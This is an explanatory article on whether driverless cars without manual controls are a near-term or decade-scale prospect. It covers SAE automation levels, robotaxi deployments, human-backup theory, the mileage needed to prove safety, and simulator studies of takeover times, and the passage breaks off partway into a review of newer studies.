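# Self-driving without a steering wheel: a near-term engineering problem or a decade-scale one?

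## What removing the steering wheel takes away, and what "full self-driving" can mean

In a self-driving car, sensors, computers and software do the driving. Several US cities already have taxi services with nobody in the driver's seat. Two companies carry the public in cars with no steering wheel or pedals, and both have charged for rides since the late summer of 2026. Whether the driverless car is nearly finished or still needs a decade of work depends a good deal on what "self-driving" means, and people use the word for very different things.

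The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering association SAE International, whose 2021 standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The standard advises against the word "self-driving". Some people use it to mean that no driver is present, others that a person is present but not driving, and others that the system does at least part of the driving. Tesla, for instance, spent years selling a feature called Full Self-Driving while requiring the owner to watch the road the whole time.

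### One closed lane at four levels

The levels differ in who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and reacts to it, and who responds when the system cannot go on (the fallback). Level 5 also differs from the rest in where the system works. Every system below it has an operational design domain: the roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker designed it to drive.

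Suppose a car is doing 45 mph in the right-hand lane. Ahead, a road crew has closed that lane with cones, and a worker is waving traffic left across the painted line.

At Level 2 the system steers and holds the speed, and the driver does everything else. The system recognizes only some of what it may meet, so at the cones the driver has to notice them, understand the worker and steer left, perhaps with no warning from the car. If the driver is looking at a phone, the car may follow its painted lane into the works. A person who neglects the task is still the driver under the standard.

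Level 3 is the lowest level at which the term automated driving system (ADS) applies. An ADS does the whole driving task while engaged, and at Level 3 the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. Suppose the manufacturer excluded road works from the system's operational design domain. When the ADS detects a closure, it issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving, and keeps driving for at least several more seconds. In that time the person has to look up, understand the scene and steer around the cones. The fallback at Level 3 is therefore still a person. If that person has fallen asleep, the car may brake to a halt in its lane, but Level 3 does not guarantee that it can find a safer place to stop.

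At Level 4, the ADS is responsible for the fallback. If it can handle the road works, it merges left and drives on. If it cannot, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself, which means a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might pull onto the shoulder or stop where it is, in front of the cones, with traffic behind it. Anyone inside is a passenger and can sleep throughout. A car that stops safely and stays there has met the requirements of Level 4, even if it never completes the trip.

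A Level 5 system has no such limits on where it drives. It must get through any roadworks that a typically skilled driver could reasonably get through, on any road in its region of the world, at any hour. A flood or a white-out snowstorm may still stop it, as either would stop a person. SAE International still counts a system as Level 5 if its maker keeps the cars inside one country for legal or business reasons.

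Makers assign the level themselves, according to what they designed the system to do, and no outside test can settle it. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean greater technical skill. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. "Level 4" therefore means little without its operational design domain.

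The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025), for example, set conditions for Zoox, an Amazon-owned company whose car has no manual controls such as a steering wheel or pedals. Under terms that ran until August 4, 2026, the cars could use only listed roads, with speed limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City, California, and 45 mph in the county around Las Vegas. They could not drive in heavy rain, snow, heavy fog or winds above 25 mph, or where large puddles or a lot of leaves hid the pavement. Plenty of ordinary driving falls outside those limits. Companies also restrict service for commercial reasons, so not every limit reflects a technical weakness. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) lists service areas for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, that range from about 50 square miles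 in Houston to 350 in Phoenix. Readers cannot tell from those areas how much of the difference comes from the software.

### Help from outside the car

A Level 4 car stuck at the cones can also use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives it information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In SAE International's example, a car reports that it cannot get past road works, a remote worker sends it a new path around the site, and the car drives that path itself. In remote driving, by contrast, the person elsewhere steers and brakes.

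A car that relies on a remote person to take over driving when the ADS cannot continue is Level 3 under the standard, even if it has no steering wheel and nobody is on board. Removing the wheel therefore does not by itself show that the car no longer needs a human fallback, since that person may be working remotely.

Most of what operators report looks like assistance. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes California's state data for the third quarter of 2026, which include 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides. The count does not separate quick confirmations from cases where a car was badly stuck, so it shows how often people are involved but is a poor measure of how much the cars need them.

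NHTSA required Zoox to do more than provide help on request. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty and attentive at all times, ready to make any car stop, stay stopped or pull over. Zoox could use remote driving only for short jobs such as recovering or repositioning a car, and it had to keep staff available who could go to any car and move it. The phrase "no human able to take over" therefore applies only to people inside the Zoox car, since people outside could stop it and eventually drive it away.

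### An empty seat and a missing wheel

Removing the driver and removing the controls are separate steps, though news coverage often conflates them. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, has one list for trips and another for vehicles. The lists include trips on which you will not need to drive and may not drive, and vehicles that you can't drive. A Waymo ride is the first kind of trip, but a person could drive the car because it still has a steering wheel and pedals. A ride in a Zoox or in Tesla's two-door Cybercab is the same kind of trip in a car that nobody on board could drive.

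At Levels 2 and 3, the steering wheel is safety equipment because the person is the fallback and needs it to take control. This reason disappears at Level 4, where the ADS has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. SAE International notes that a maker may choose to block passengers from taking over, because a sudden grab at the wheel can cause a crash. A passenger in a car without controls may still have some way to demand a stop, such as an emergency lever.

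But the wheel has other uses. It lets a person finish a trip that leaves the operational design domain, such as one that leads down an unmapped farm road or into a snowstorm. It also lets a police officer or mechanic move a car that has stopped in a bad place, if the company allows it. During development, it lets a test driver take over from the system, so a company whose car has no controls must do that part of its testing in another vehicle or find another way to intervene.

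A taxi fleet can cope with all of this. It can refuse a trip that leaves its area, and it can send a crew to fetch a stranded car. Someone who owns one car can do neither very well, so removing the wheel is a modest step for a fleet in a mapped city but a much larger one for a family car. The fleet's support also means that a missing wheel is only indirect evidence of how well the car drives. The same ADS could drive the same street equally well in a car with a wheel. Leaving the wheel out shows that the maker is confident enough to rely on the ADS, the remote staff and the recovery crew for every trip the car accepts.

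### Who carries passengers in December 2026

Waymo carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, or in 13 operating areas by the company's own count, reported in Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). None of them now has freeway rides, which Waymo suspended in November. The fleet had at least 3,800 cars in September, according to Herger. California alone had 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides that month, about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard. Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week nationwide in February. Since a little over half the cars on Herger's list are in California, the national total in September may have been around 600,000 a week, or less if the newer fleets are not as busy. Two companies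 carry passengers in cars without manual controls, each in a much smaller area. Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco later that year, at first free of charge because NHTSA's terms ruled out fares. It planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas on August 10, 2026, under a federal exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*, though its fleet may be far smaller. Tesla is deploying about 1,000 Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, which the public can book through its app, while NHTSA investigates how Tesla certified them, according to ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles with no brakes* (2026).

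### Three claims in one question

"Cars can soon drive with no human able to take over" could mean in a limited area, at large scale and acceptable cost, or anywhere a person could drive. Someone can accept the first claim and think the last is fantasy, and much of the disagreement about self-driving cars comes from people defending one claim and attacking another. "Near-term" and "decade-scale" also need dates. It is reasonable to define near-term as by the end of 2030 and decade-scale as 2036 or later. If the cars arrive between those dates, neither side will have been right.

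| Claim | The near-term answer is right if | The decade-scale answer is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless in a limited area | Paid services in cars without manual controls still run at the end of 2030, in more cities than today | Failures or regulators end today's services, and none returns before 2036 |
| Driverless at large scale and acceptable cost | By the end of 2030 US fleets provide ten million paid rides a week, freeways included, at fares that cover the costs | This happens in 2036 or later, or never |
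| Driverless anywhere a person could drive | By the end of 2030 people can buy a car without manual controls and take it wherever a typical driver could go | This happens in 2036 or later, or never |

The limited-area claim is already true in its simplest form, since passengers now ride in cars without steering wheels. It is still unclear whether these services will last and spread. There is little evidence so far because Zoox has carried the public in such cars only since September 2025 and Tesla only since September 2026, while Waymo's longer record comes from cars that still have steering wheels.

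The threshold of ten million rides in the large-scale claim is a judgment call. In February, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, expected more than one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). The threshold is ten times that because it would be hard to reach just by adding cars where the service already works. The cost condition is also demanding. Hubbard finds that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard, and that remote help held steady between quarters at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, so the work for remote staff grew along with the driving. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter on revenue of $372 million. Because the division includes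 other businesses and Waymo is paying for a rapid expansion, these accounts don't yet show whether a mature service would lose money.

Driving anywhere is Level 5, and it is what many people picture when they hear "full self-driving". It matters most to people who cannot drive at all. As SAE International notes, only a Level 5 car could meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for someone who can drive. The claim also covers privately owned cars, but a car sold as needing no supervision might be a Level 4 car for freeways only. Its owner could sleep until the exit but would then have to drive, or the car would stop somewhere short of home. Such a car would still need a steering wheel, and it would support only the limited-area claim. The Waymo, Zoox and Tesla services are company fleets working inside chosen areas, so their success so far is weak evidence about a car that its owner can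 take anywhere.

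## Theory: why a human backup may fail, and why rare events slow the proof

Researchers who study automation have doubted for more than forty years that a self-driving car is safer with someone on board who can take over. Their doubts are the main argument for cars without manual controls, and a reason to remove the steering wheel early. A separate body of theory, about proving safety, gives reason to expect a long wait. Fatal crashes are so rare per mile, and happen in so many ways, that a company may have to drive an enormous distance before anyone can tell how safe its cars are.

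### The argument against a human backup

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works.
2. People who stop driving get worse at it.
3. The machine hands over the cases it cannot handle, often with little warning.
4. Controls within a passenger's reach are a hazard, because the passenger may use them when the car was doing fine.
5. So once the machine is reliable enough, a human backup prevents few crashes and may cause more than it prevents.

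The first three premises come from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noticed that designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, yet leave those same people "to do the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, the operator has to watch for trouble and deal with it when it comes.

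Research on keeping watch goes back to the psychologist Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s and 50s. Drawing on that work, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can alert the person to a problem, but someone still has to keep watch in case the alarm fails.

Drivers seem to behave much like radar operators. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed studies of partly automated driving and the older work on attention. Performance declines mostly in the first 15 minutes, then levels off. They also cite an analysis of one partly automated car that needed something from its driver only every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph.

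*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports an experiment in which people watched for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly, and they found the job stressful. Researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech University ran a similar 40-minute drive with 60 people, whose accuracy fell by 7% to 21%, according to the trade site Electronics360. These results may understate the problem, because an experiment has to show drivers far more hazards than a real road would to measure a detection rate. But fear of a fatal crash may keep drivers more alert on a real road than in a simulator. The first premise looks sound for Level 2, where the driver must watch the road. It matters less at Level 3, where the car monitors the road and alerts the driver to take over.

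The premise about practice is less secure. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who has only monitored a process for a long time may lose that skill, and so overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. Emergencies make this worse because they require more skill than usual.

The best evidence comes from pilots, and it is mixed. Casner, in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014), reported that pilots kept their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking, such as working out the next navigational step or recognizing a failed instrument. Werfelman, in *Use It or Lose It* (2015), noted that the hand skills held up even among pilots who said they seldom practiced them. But *Flying the Needles* (2016), a test of 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach, concluded that automation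 erodes fine control. That study compared groups with different amounts of practice and training, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

Almost all the evidence that drivers lose skill is self-reported. Loss of driving skill was one of four themes in interviews with 60 Australians for *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*. A driver with twenty years' experience probably won't forget how to brake after a few months of automated driving. Bainbridge's worry about the next generation is more serious. Automated plants in 1983 relied on people who had once run them by hand, and later operators would never have had those skills. The same could happen to people who grow up with self-driving cars. Bainbridge's remedy was a short period of manual work in every shift, or simulator practice. Car owners could do the equivalent, though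 regular compulsory driving would remove some of the reason for buying the car.

The third premise is that a person needs time to understand the situation the machine hands over. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once cannot do that. Pilots may have several minutes to diagnose a problem, whereas drivers have seconds, according to Ben Morrison, a researcher quoted in Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*.

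However, a case that is hard for the machine need not be hard for a person. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, describes two similar scenes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. In the other, a road worker holds up a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop for both, but at the ordinary sign it may go once the pedestrian has crossed, while at the roadworks it has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. Most adults would see the difference immediately. The premise therefore holds for sudden trouble but fails when the car can stop and wait for an answer, which can come from someone outside the car.

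The fourth premise has the least evidence and rests mainly on SAE International's point about sudden grabs at the wheel. Bainbridge mentions a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators switching the process to manual. Those operators were trained, and Bainbridge does not report any damage. A frightened or drunk passenger would presumably do worse. This is a good reason to lock the controls while the ADS drives, but a weak reason to leave out the wheel, because locked controls could still be unlocked for the police or a mechanic.

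### How a better machine can give a worse result

The premise about watching has an awkward consequence. If drivers pay less attention as the machine improves, the combination of the two can get more dangerous. The numbers in this table are invented to show how:

| Machine errors per million miles | Share the driver misses | Errors that get through | Errors with no driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 100 |
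| 10 | 20% | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the car errs so often that the driver stays alert and catches 99 of the 100 errors. In the second, the car makes only 10 errors, but the driver has relaxed and misses 2 of them, so twice as many get through. More errors get through whenever the share the driver misses grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks.

Koopman (2019) calls this stretch the "valley of degraded supervision". A car in this range is dangerous because it fails too rarely to keep its supervisor alert but too often to do without one. Koopman's curves are hypothetical too, so they show that the valley could exist but not how deep it is or where any real car stands. It still makes sense for a company testing cars on public roads to supervise its test drivers more strictly as the cars improve from poor to fairly good, even though its instinct may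 be to relax. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) builds a safety case for road tests around the same effect.

In the second row, removing the driver raises the errors from 2 to 10, as the last column shows. While the machine errs that often, an inattentive backup is still much better than none. The arithmetic therefore doesn't prove that the driver should go, though people sometimes take it that way.

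Removing the driver reduces errors only if the driver also causes some. Suppose the driver in the third row wrongly grabs the wheel 0.6 times per million miles, and each grab counts as an error. The total with a driver is then 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, slightly more than the machine's 1 error alone. Let *e* be the machine's errors, *m* the share of them the driver misses and *w* the driver's wrong interventions. Removing the driver helps when they cause more errors than they catch, or *w* > *e*(1 − *m*). As the machine improves, *e* shrinks and this condition gets easier to meet. With the same 0.6 wrong grabs, the driver in the second row would still clearly reduce errors.

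So the argument against the human backup holds only for a machine that is already very good. On the way there, a firm that sells Level 2 cars and improves them year by year goes through the valley with its customers as supervisors, while a firm that develops a taxi service uses paid test drivers, whom it can train and monitor.

### What a person on board can still do

Some evidence about attention supports the human backup. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave people visual tasks of various lengths and then showed them a road scene. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often or how fast they spotted an imminent hazard ahead. The researchers suggest that such a hazard captures attention automatically. That helps with a truck stopped in the lane, but much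 less with a danger that is not yet obvious. The participants also only had to press a button, which is easier than steering around the truck. Experiments on takeover time measure that harder task directly.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay on Bainbridge's theme, offers a broader defense. It argues that variability in human performance, which engineers tend to treat as a liability, is an asset without which few of their own procedures and automated systems would work. Drivers do cope with situations nobody prepared them for, usually by slowing down and working out what to do. But this requires a person who is paying attention and able to drive. A steering wheel doesn't help a blind passenger or a child, and robotaxis often drive with nobody aboard.

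Manual controls also let someone, such as a firefighter, move a stuck car immediately. This benefit does not depend on vigilance, and it remains even if all four premises are true. Recovery crews and remote driving can replace part of it, but they cost money and take minutes longer.

Bainbridge judged whether a system could do without its operator by the consequences of stopping it. Where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should do it automatically. A response needed within seconds must also be automatic, and if no reliable one exists and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. By that test, the case for leaving out the wheel is good on a 25 mph city street, where stopping usually does little harm. It is weaker on a freeway, where a stopped car is a danger, and weakest on a remote road in winter with no crew for many miles. The theory supports driverless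 cars in limited areas much more than it supports a family car that can go anywhere.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Whether to remove the human therefore depends on how safely the machine drives, which can be measured directly by letting it drive and counting the deaths.

Suppose human drivers have a rate of λ deaths per mile, and a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous. The chance that the fleet drives *n* miles with no deaths is about e^(−λn). If *n* is so large that this chance is only 5% and still nobody has died, there is good reason to think that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than λ. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

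*n* = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it arrived at 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's whole test fleet had then driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode. A fleet of 3,800 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's in September 2026, could drive the 275 million miles in four months at the same speed if the cars never stopped to charge.

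A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a one in twenty chance of passing the test by having none. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate precisely, or to show an improvement, and repeated the sums for injuries and crashes:

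| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if none occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The fleet's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

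The last row assumes that a fleet really is 20% safer and has an 80% chance of showing this. If a 50% chance is enough, the distance for deaths falls to 5 billion miles. For a fleet only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

These figures are correct, but judging a driverless car need not take decades, because large improvements show up much sooner than small ones. A fleet with half the human death rate would need a little under 2 billion miles for the same 80% chance, by an exact version of the calculation. Brad Templeton's blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* makes a similar point about a car ten times safer than people, though Templeton did not expect the first cars to be that good. Injuries and crashes also give answers far sooner than deaths. Hubbard's figures on remote help imply that Waymo drove about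 33 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the distances for injuries and crashes are within its reach, but the 11 billion miles for deaths are not.

The calculation also ignores any testing done before the car went on the road. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (December 2025) finds it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence justified by earlier testing. Even with this approach, the contributor says, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on the initial confidence.

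Other complications can increase the test miles required. The human benchmark changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It also covers all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, so it suits a car that can go anywhere better than a taxi on city streets. If human drivers on a taxi's streets have half the average death rate, the required distance doubles from 275 million miles to 550 million. Companies also keep changing their software, and miles driven on an old version count toward the new one only if the new one is at least as safe.

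### The long tail

Companies also fix the failures they count. In his long-tail argument, Koopman explains why making the cars safe by driving them and fixing each failure may take far longer than early progress suggests.

Imagine two fleets, again with invented numbers, that each fail 10 times per million miles. The first has 10 types of failure, each occurring once per million miles. The second has 10,000 types, each occurring once per billion miles. Both companies permanently fix each type the first time they see it, and both drive 10 million miles.

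If a type of failure occurs once every *T* miles on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* miles is 1 − e^(−n/T). In the first fleet *n*/*T* is 10, so the company has seen and fixed nearly every type, and failures almost stop. In the second fleet *n*/*T* is 0.01, so the company has seen only about 1% of the types, and the rate has fallen from 10 failures per million miles to 9.9. Its engineers have fixed about a hundred types of failure, and the next failure will almost certainly be of a new type.

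*Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop by Koopman (2018), gives the original version, which is even starker. In it, the fleet meets a dangerous surprise every million miles and drives a billion miles in testing. Testing finds practically all the surprises if there are 100 kinds, but if there are 100,000 kinds, the company fixes about 1% of them, and the distance between surprises grows from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

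No one knows which hypothetical fleet real fleets resemble. One of Koopman's slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Real failures probably include some common types and a great many rare ones. If so, a company improves quickly while it fixes the common types, then slows down. Rapid early progress is therefore a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

The rare types can be ordinary. In his 2026 article, Koopman counts anything missing from or underrepresented in the training data as an edge case, including new combinations of familiar things. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had never been trained on scenes with rain or roadworks.

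A small operational design domain limits the types of rare event a car is likely to meet, since a taxi that stays in Las Vegas will rarely meet a snowplow. Expanding the domain brings those types back. Expansion also speeds up learning, because a fleet that drives a billion miles a year would meet about 63% of the second fleet's 10,000 types in the first year. But it would meet them in traffic, with people in and around the cars. The argument therefore applies mostly to driverless service at large scale and to self-driving that works anywhere.

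### Simulation, broader fixes and safe stops

Developers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. O'Kelly (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, describes a way to make dangerous situations more frequent than in real traffic and then correct for this when estimating the risk. In a highway scenario, it was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation. It was 10 to 300 times faster per processor than real-world testing, so a thousand processors would make it at least 10,000 times faster. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains the benefit with the example of one car following another. At most speeds and distances nothing happens, so nearly all random tests cover safe cases and provide little information about the few in which sudden braking causes a collision.

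This largely solves the mileage problem for dangers that engineers already know how to describe, but it helps much less with unknown ones. The estimate is only as good as its traffic model, and simulation, as Koopman told the NASA workshop, "only tests things you have thought of". Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) also warn of the pesticide paradox, an idea from software testing. If engineers rerun the same tests and fix bugs until everything passes, they remove only the bugs those tests can find. In the invented example, simulation would help engineers fix the first fleet quickly, but it would help with the second only if someone, or some program, could come up with the 10,000 types in advance.

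A more promising reply is that one fix can cover many types. In the long-tail arithmetic, a car that learns to avoid fallen ladders learns nothing about fallen mattresses. Suppose instead that the second fleet's 10,000 types form 100 families of 100, and that fixing one type fixes its whole family. Each family then causes a failure about once per 10 million miles. After 10 million miles, the company has seen and fixed 63% of the families, which eliminates 63% of the failures rather than 1%.

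Much of the dispute is about how well the fixes generalize. In *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), the self-driving developer Mobileye promotes its own tools, which use semantic reasoning and generative AI to identify rare failures and train the system on them. Koopman doubts that retraining always fixes even the failures a company knows about. He cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles most of the steps from camera image to steering, but he calls this speculation.

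The last reply is that a car doesn't need to diagnose the problem. If it can't interpret what is ahead, it can still slow down, pull over and stop. For that it needs one general skill, detecting unfamiliar situations, instead of 10,000 specific ones. If the second fleet's cars detected 90% of their unfamiliar situations in time and stopped safely, their failures would drop from 10 per million miles to 1, even if none of the underlying problems were fixed. This is Bainbridge's automatic shutdown, and it is the best answer to the long tail for slow traffic in a limited area.

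Stopping safely depends on the car noticing that something is wrong. Koopman wrote in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that self-driving cars would need to detect surprises, and his 2026 article still describes this as far from solved. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. Stopping also gets less safe when many cars do it at once. Yoshida recounts in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled during San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 and snarled traffic across the city.

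A stopped car often needs a remote human assistant to get it going again, which brings back some of Bainbridge's problems. An assistant who answers requests all day can stay alert more easily than one who watches for rare emergencies, but still hasn't seen how each situation began. Koopman thinks that understanding it could take tens of seconds or longer. Assistants also make mistakes that the car cannot correct. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) attributes a robotaxi's illegal passing of a school bus in Austin to a remote assistant's mistake.

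Koopman nevertheless regards remote assistants as the industry's real solution to the long tail. He says that training cars on enough rare events for people to accept the remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all. He offers no calculation for the decade, and the forecast is about cars that handle rare events on their own. It is a reason to doubt that a car that can go anywhere without help will arrive soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt a taxi fleet with enough remote staff. His doubts about such a fleet are whether the staff can respond well enough and whether the company can afford them.

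## Experiments on how long drivers need to take over

A Level 3 car relies on the person in the driver's seat to take over when it signals, even if that person is reading or watching a film. Its maker has to decide how much warning to give. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how long drivers need, nearly all in driving simulators. On average, drivers steer or brake about three seconds after the signal, but they take longer to gain steady control, and a few people take many times the average to respond.

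The results matter most for privately owned cars that drive themselves on some roads and need their owners to drive on the rest. Manufacturers can sell such cars long before anyone builds one that can drive itself everywhere. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has no driver to take over, so these experiments have little bearing on driverless service, whether in a limited area or at large scale.

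### One experiment, step by step

Many later teams borrowed parts of the experiment in *Take over!* (2013), by Gold, Damböck and colleagues. The 32 people who rode in the automated car were BMW employees with an average age of 28. Each sat in a full-size car on a moving platform, facing a 180-degree screen. After a practice drive, they let the car drive itself along a three-lane freeway at up to 120 km/h (75 mph). The researchers told them the system was flawless and they didn't need to watch it unless it alerted them. To keep the participants' eyes off the road, the researchers gave them a visual task on a screen for 30 seconds at a time, with a minute's break in between, and displayed a score to make it more absorbing.

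After about 14 minutes, while the driver was busy with the task, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident blocking the right lane. At the same moment, the car issued a takeover request by sounding a tone and lighting an icon on the dashboard. The time budget, which is how long the car would take to reach the wreck if nobody acted, was 5 seconds for half the drivers and 7 for the other half. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane. That lane was empty, but they had to check their mirrors and look over their shoulders to know it.

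To take over, a driver has to look up from the screen to the road, put their hands on the wheel, work out what is wrong, and choose between braking and steering. Takeover time ends when the driver first steers or brakes on purpose. A hand landing on the wheel can turn it slightly, so Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate only if it turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pushed the brake pedal 10% of the way down. Other teams have used other limits or counted the press of a button, which makes their results harder to compare.

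On average, drivers given 5 seconds to take over first braked after 2.06 seconds and first steered after 2.27. Drivers given 7 seconds took longer, braking after 3.10 seconds and steering after 3.65. A separate group drove the same road by hand, with no alarm, and reacted in roughly half the time.

### The average, and what changes it

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 such experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments provided 520 mean or median takeover times, one for each condition tested. The times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

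The researchers then used three methods to study what makes takeovers faster or slower. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as with and without a device in the hand. Little else differs between such conditions, so these comparisons are good evidence of cause, but each used only 4 to 17 studies. Second, they compared conditions across all the experiments, which uses far more data but doesn't separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together. Third, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor with the others held fixed and allows for differences between studies. The table shows how many seconds each change adds to or subtracts from the average takeover time. The last two columns are differences between the averages that Zhang and colleagues reported.

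| Change | Within experiments | Across experiments | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 | +1.70 | +1.28 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 | +1.07 | +0.56 |
| Doing a visual task | +0.29 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 | +0.26 | +0.43 |
| Sound in the request | −1.41 | +0.47 | −0.51 |
| Vibration in the request | −1.41 | −0.44 | −0.35 |
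| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | – | – |

The three methods' results agree on most rows but differ on sound. Across experiments, drivers took over more slowly when the request included a sound, probably because studies of Level 3 cars used sounds more often and also gave drivers more distracting tasks and longer time budgets. When the model accounts for those differences, sound shortens takeovers by half a second. The larger figure of 1.41 seconds comes from five or fewer studies and compares sound with a purely visual alert, which drivers can easily miss while looking at a phone.

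Drivers with more time use more of it, to check the mirrors or sit up properly, so average takeover time reflects how soon they choose to act as well as how soon they can. The shortest average, 0.87 seconds, comes from an experiment by de Winter and colleagues in which participants only had to brake for a bright red stop sign. The longest, 19.79 seconds, comes from Politis and colleagues, who gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Nothing suggests those drivers would have needed 20 seconds in an emergency.

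Motivation may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even between groups with average ages of 23 and 67. Older people generally react more slowly, but they may be more careful and take over sooner than they have to.

A handheld device physically obstructs drivers as well as distracting them. In Zhang's own experiments on the stages of a takeover, drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the wheel than to notice and understand the alert, especially when their arms had far to move. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted screen instead.

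Practice is the factor most likely to make the 2.72-second figure too low. People responded about a second faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition, so many of the pooled times come from people who had just practiced. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, a study of 20 drivers in real rush-hour traffic, also found that drivers got quicker with exposure. An owner who has to take over for the first time in three months will not have had that practice.

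### Where newer reviews differ

Two newer reviews cover much of the same material. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles but did not calculate a new average. They cite the earlier average of 2.72 seconds and argue that designers should pay more attention to the variation around it.

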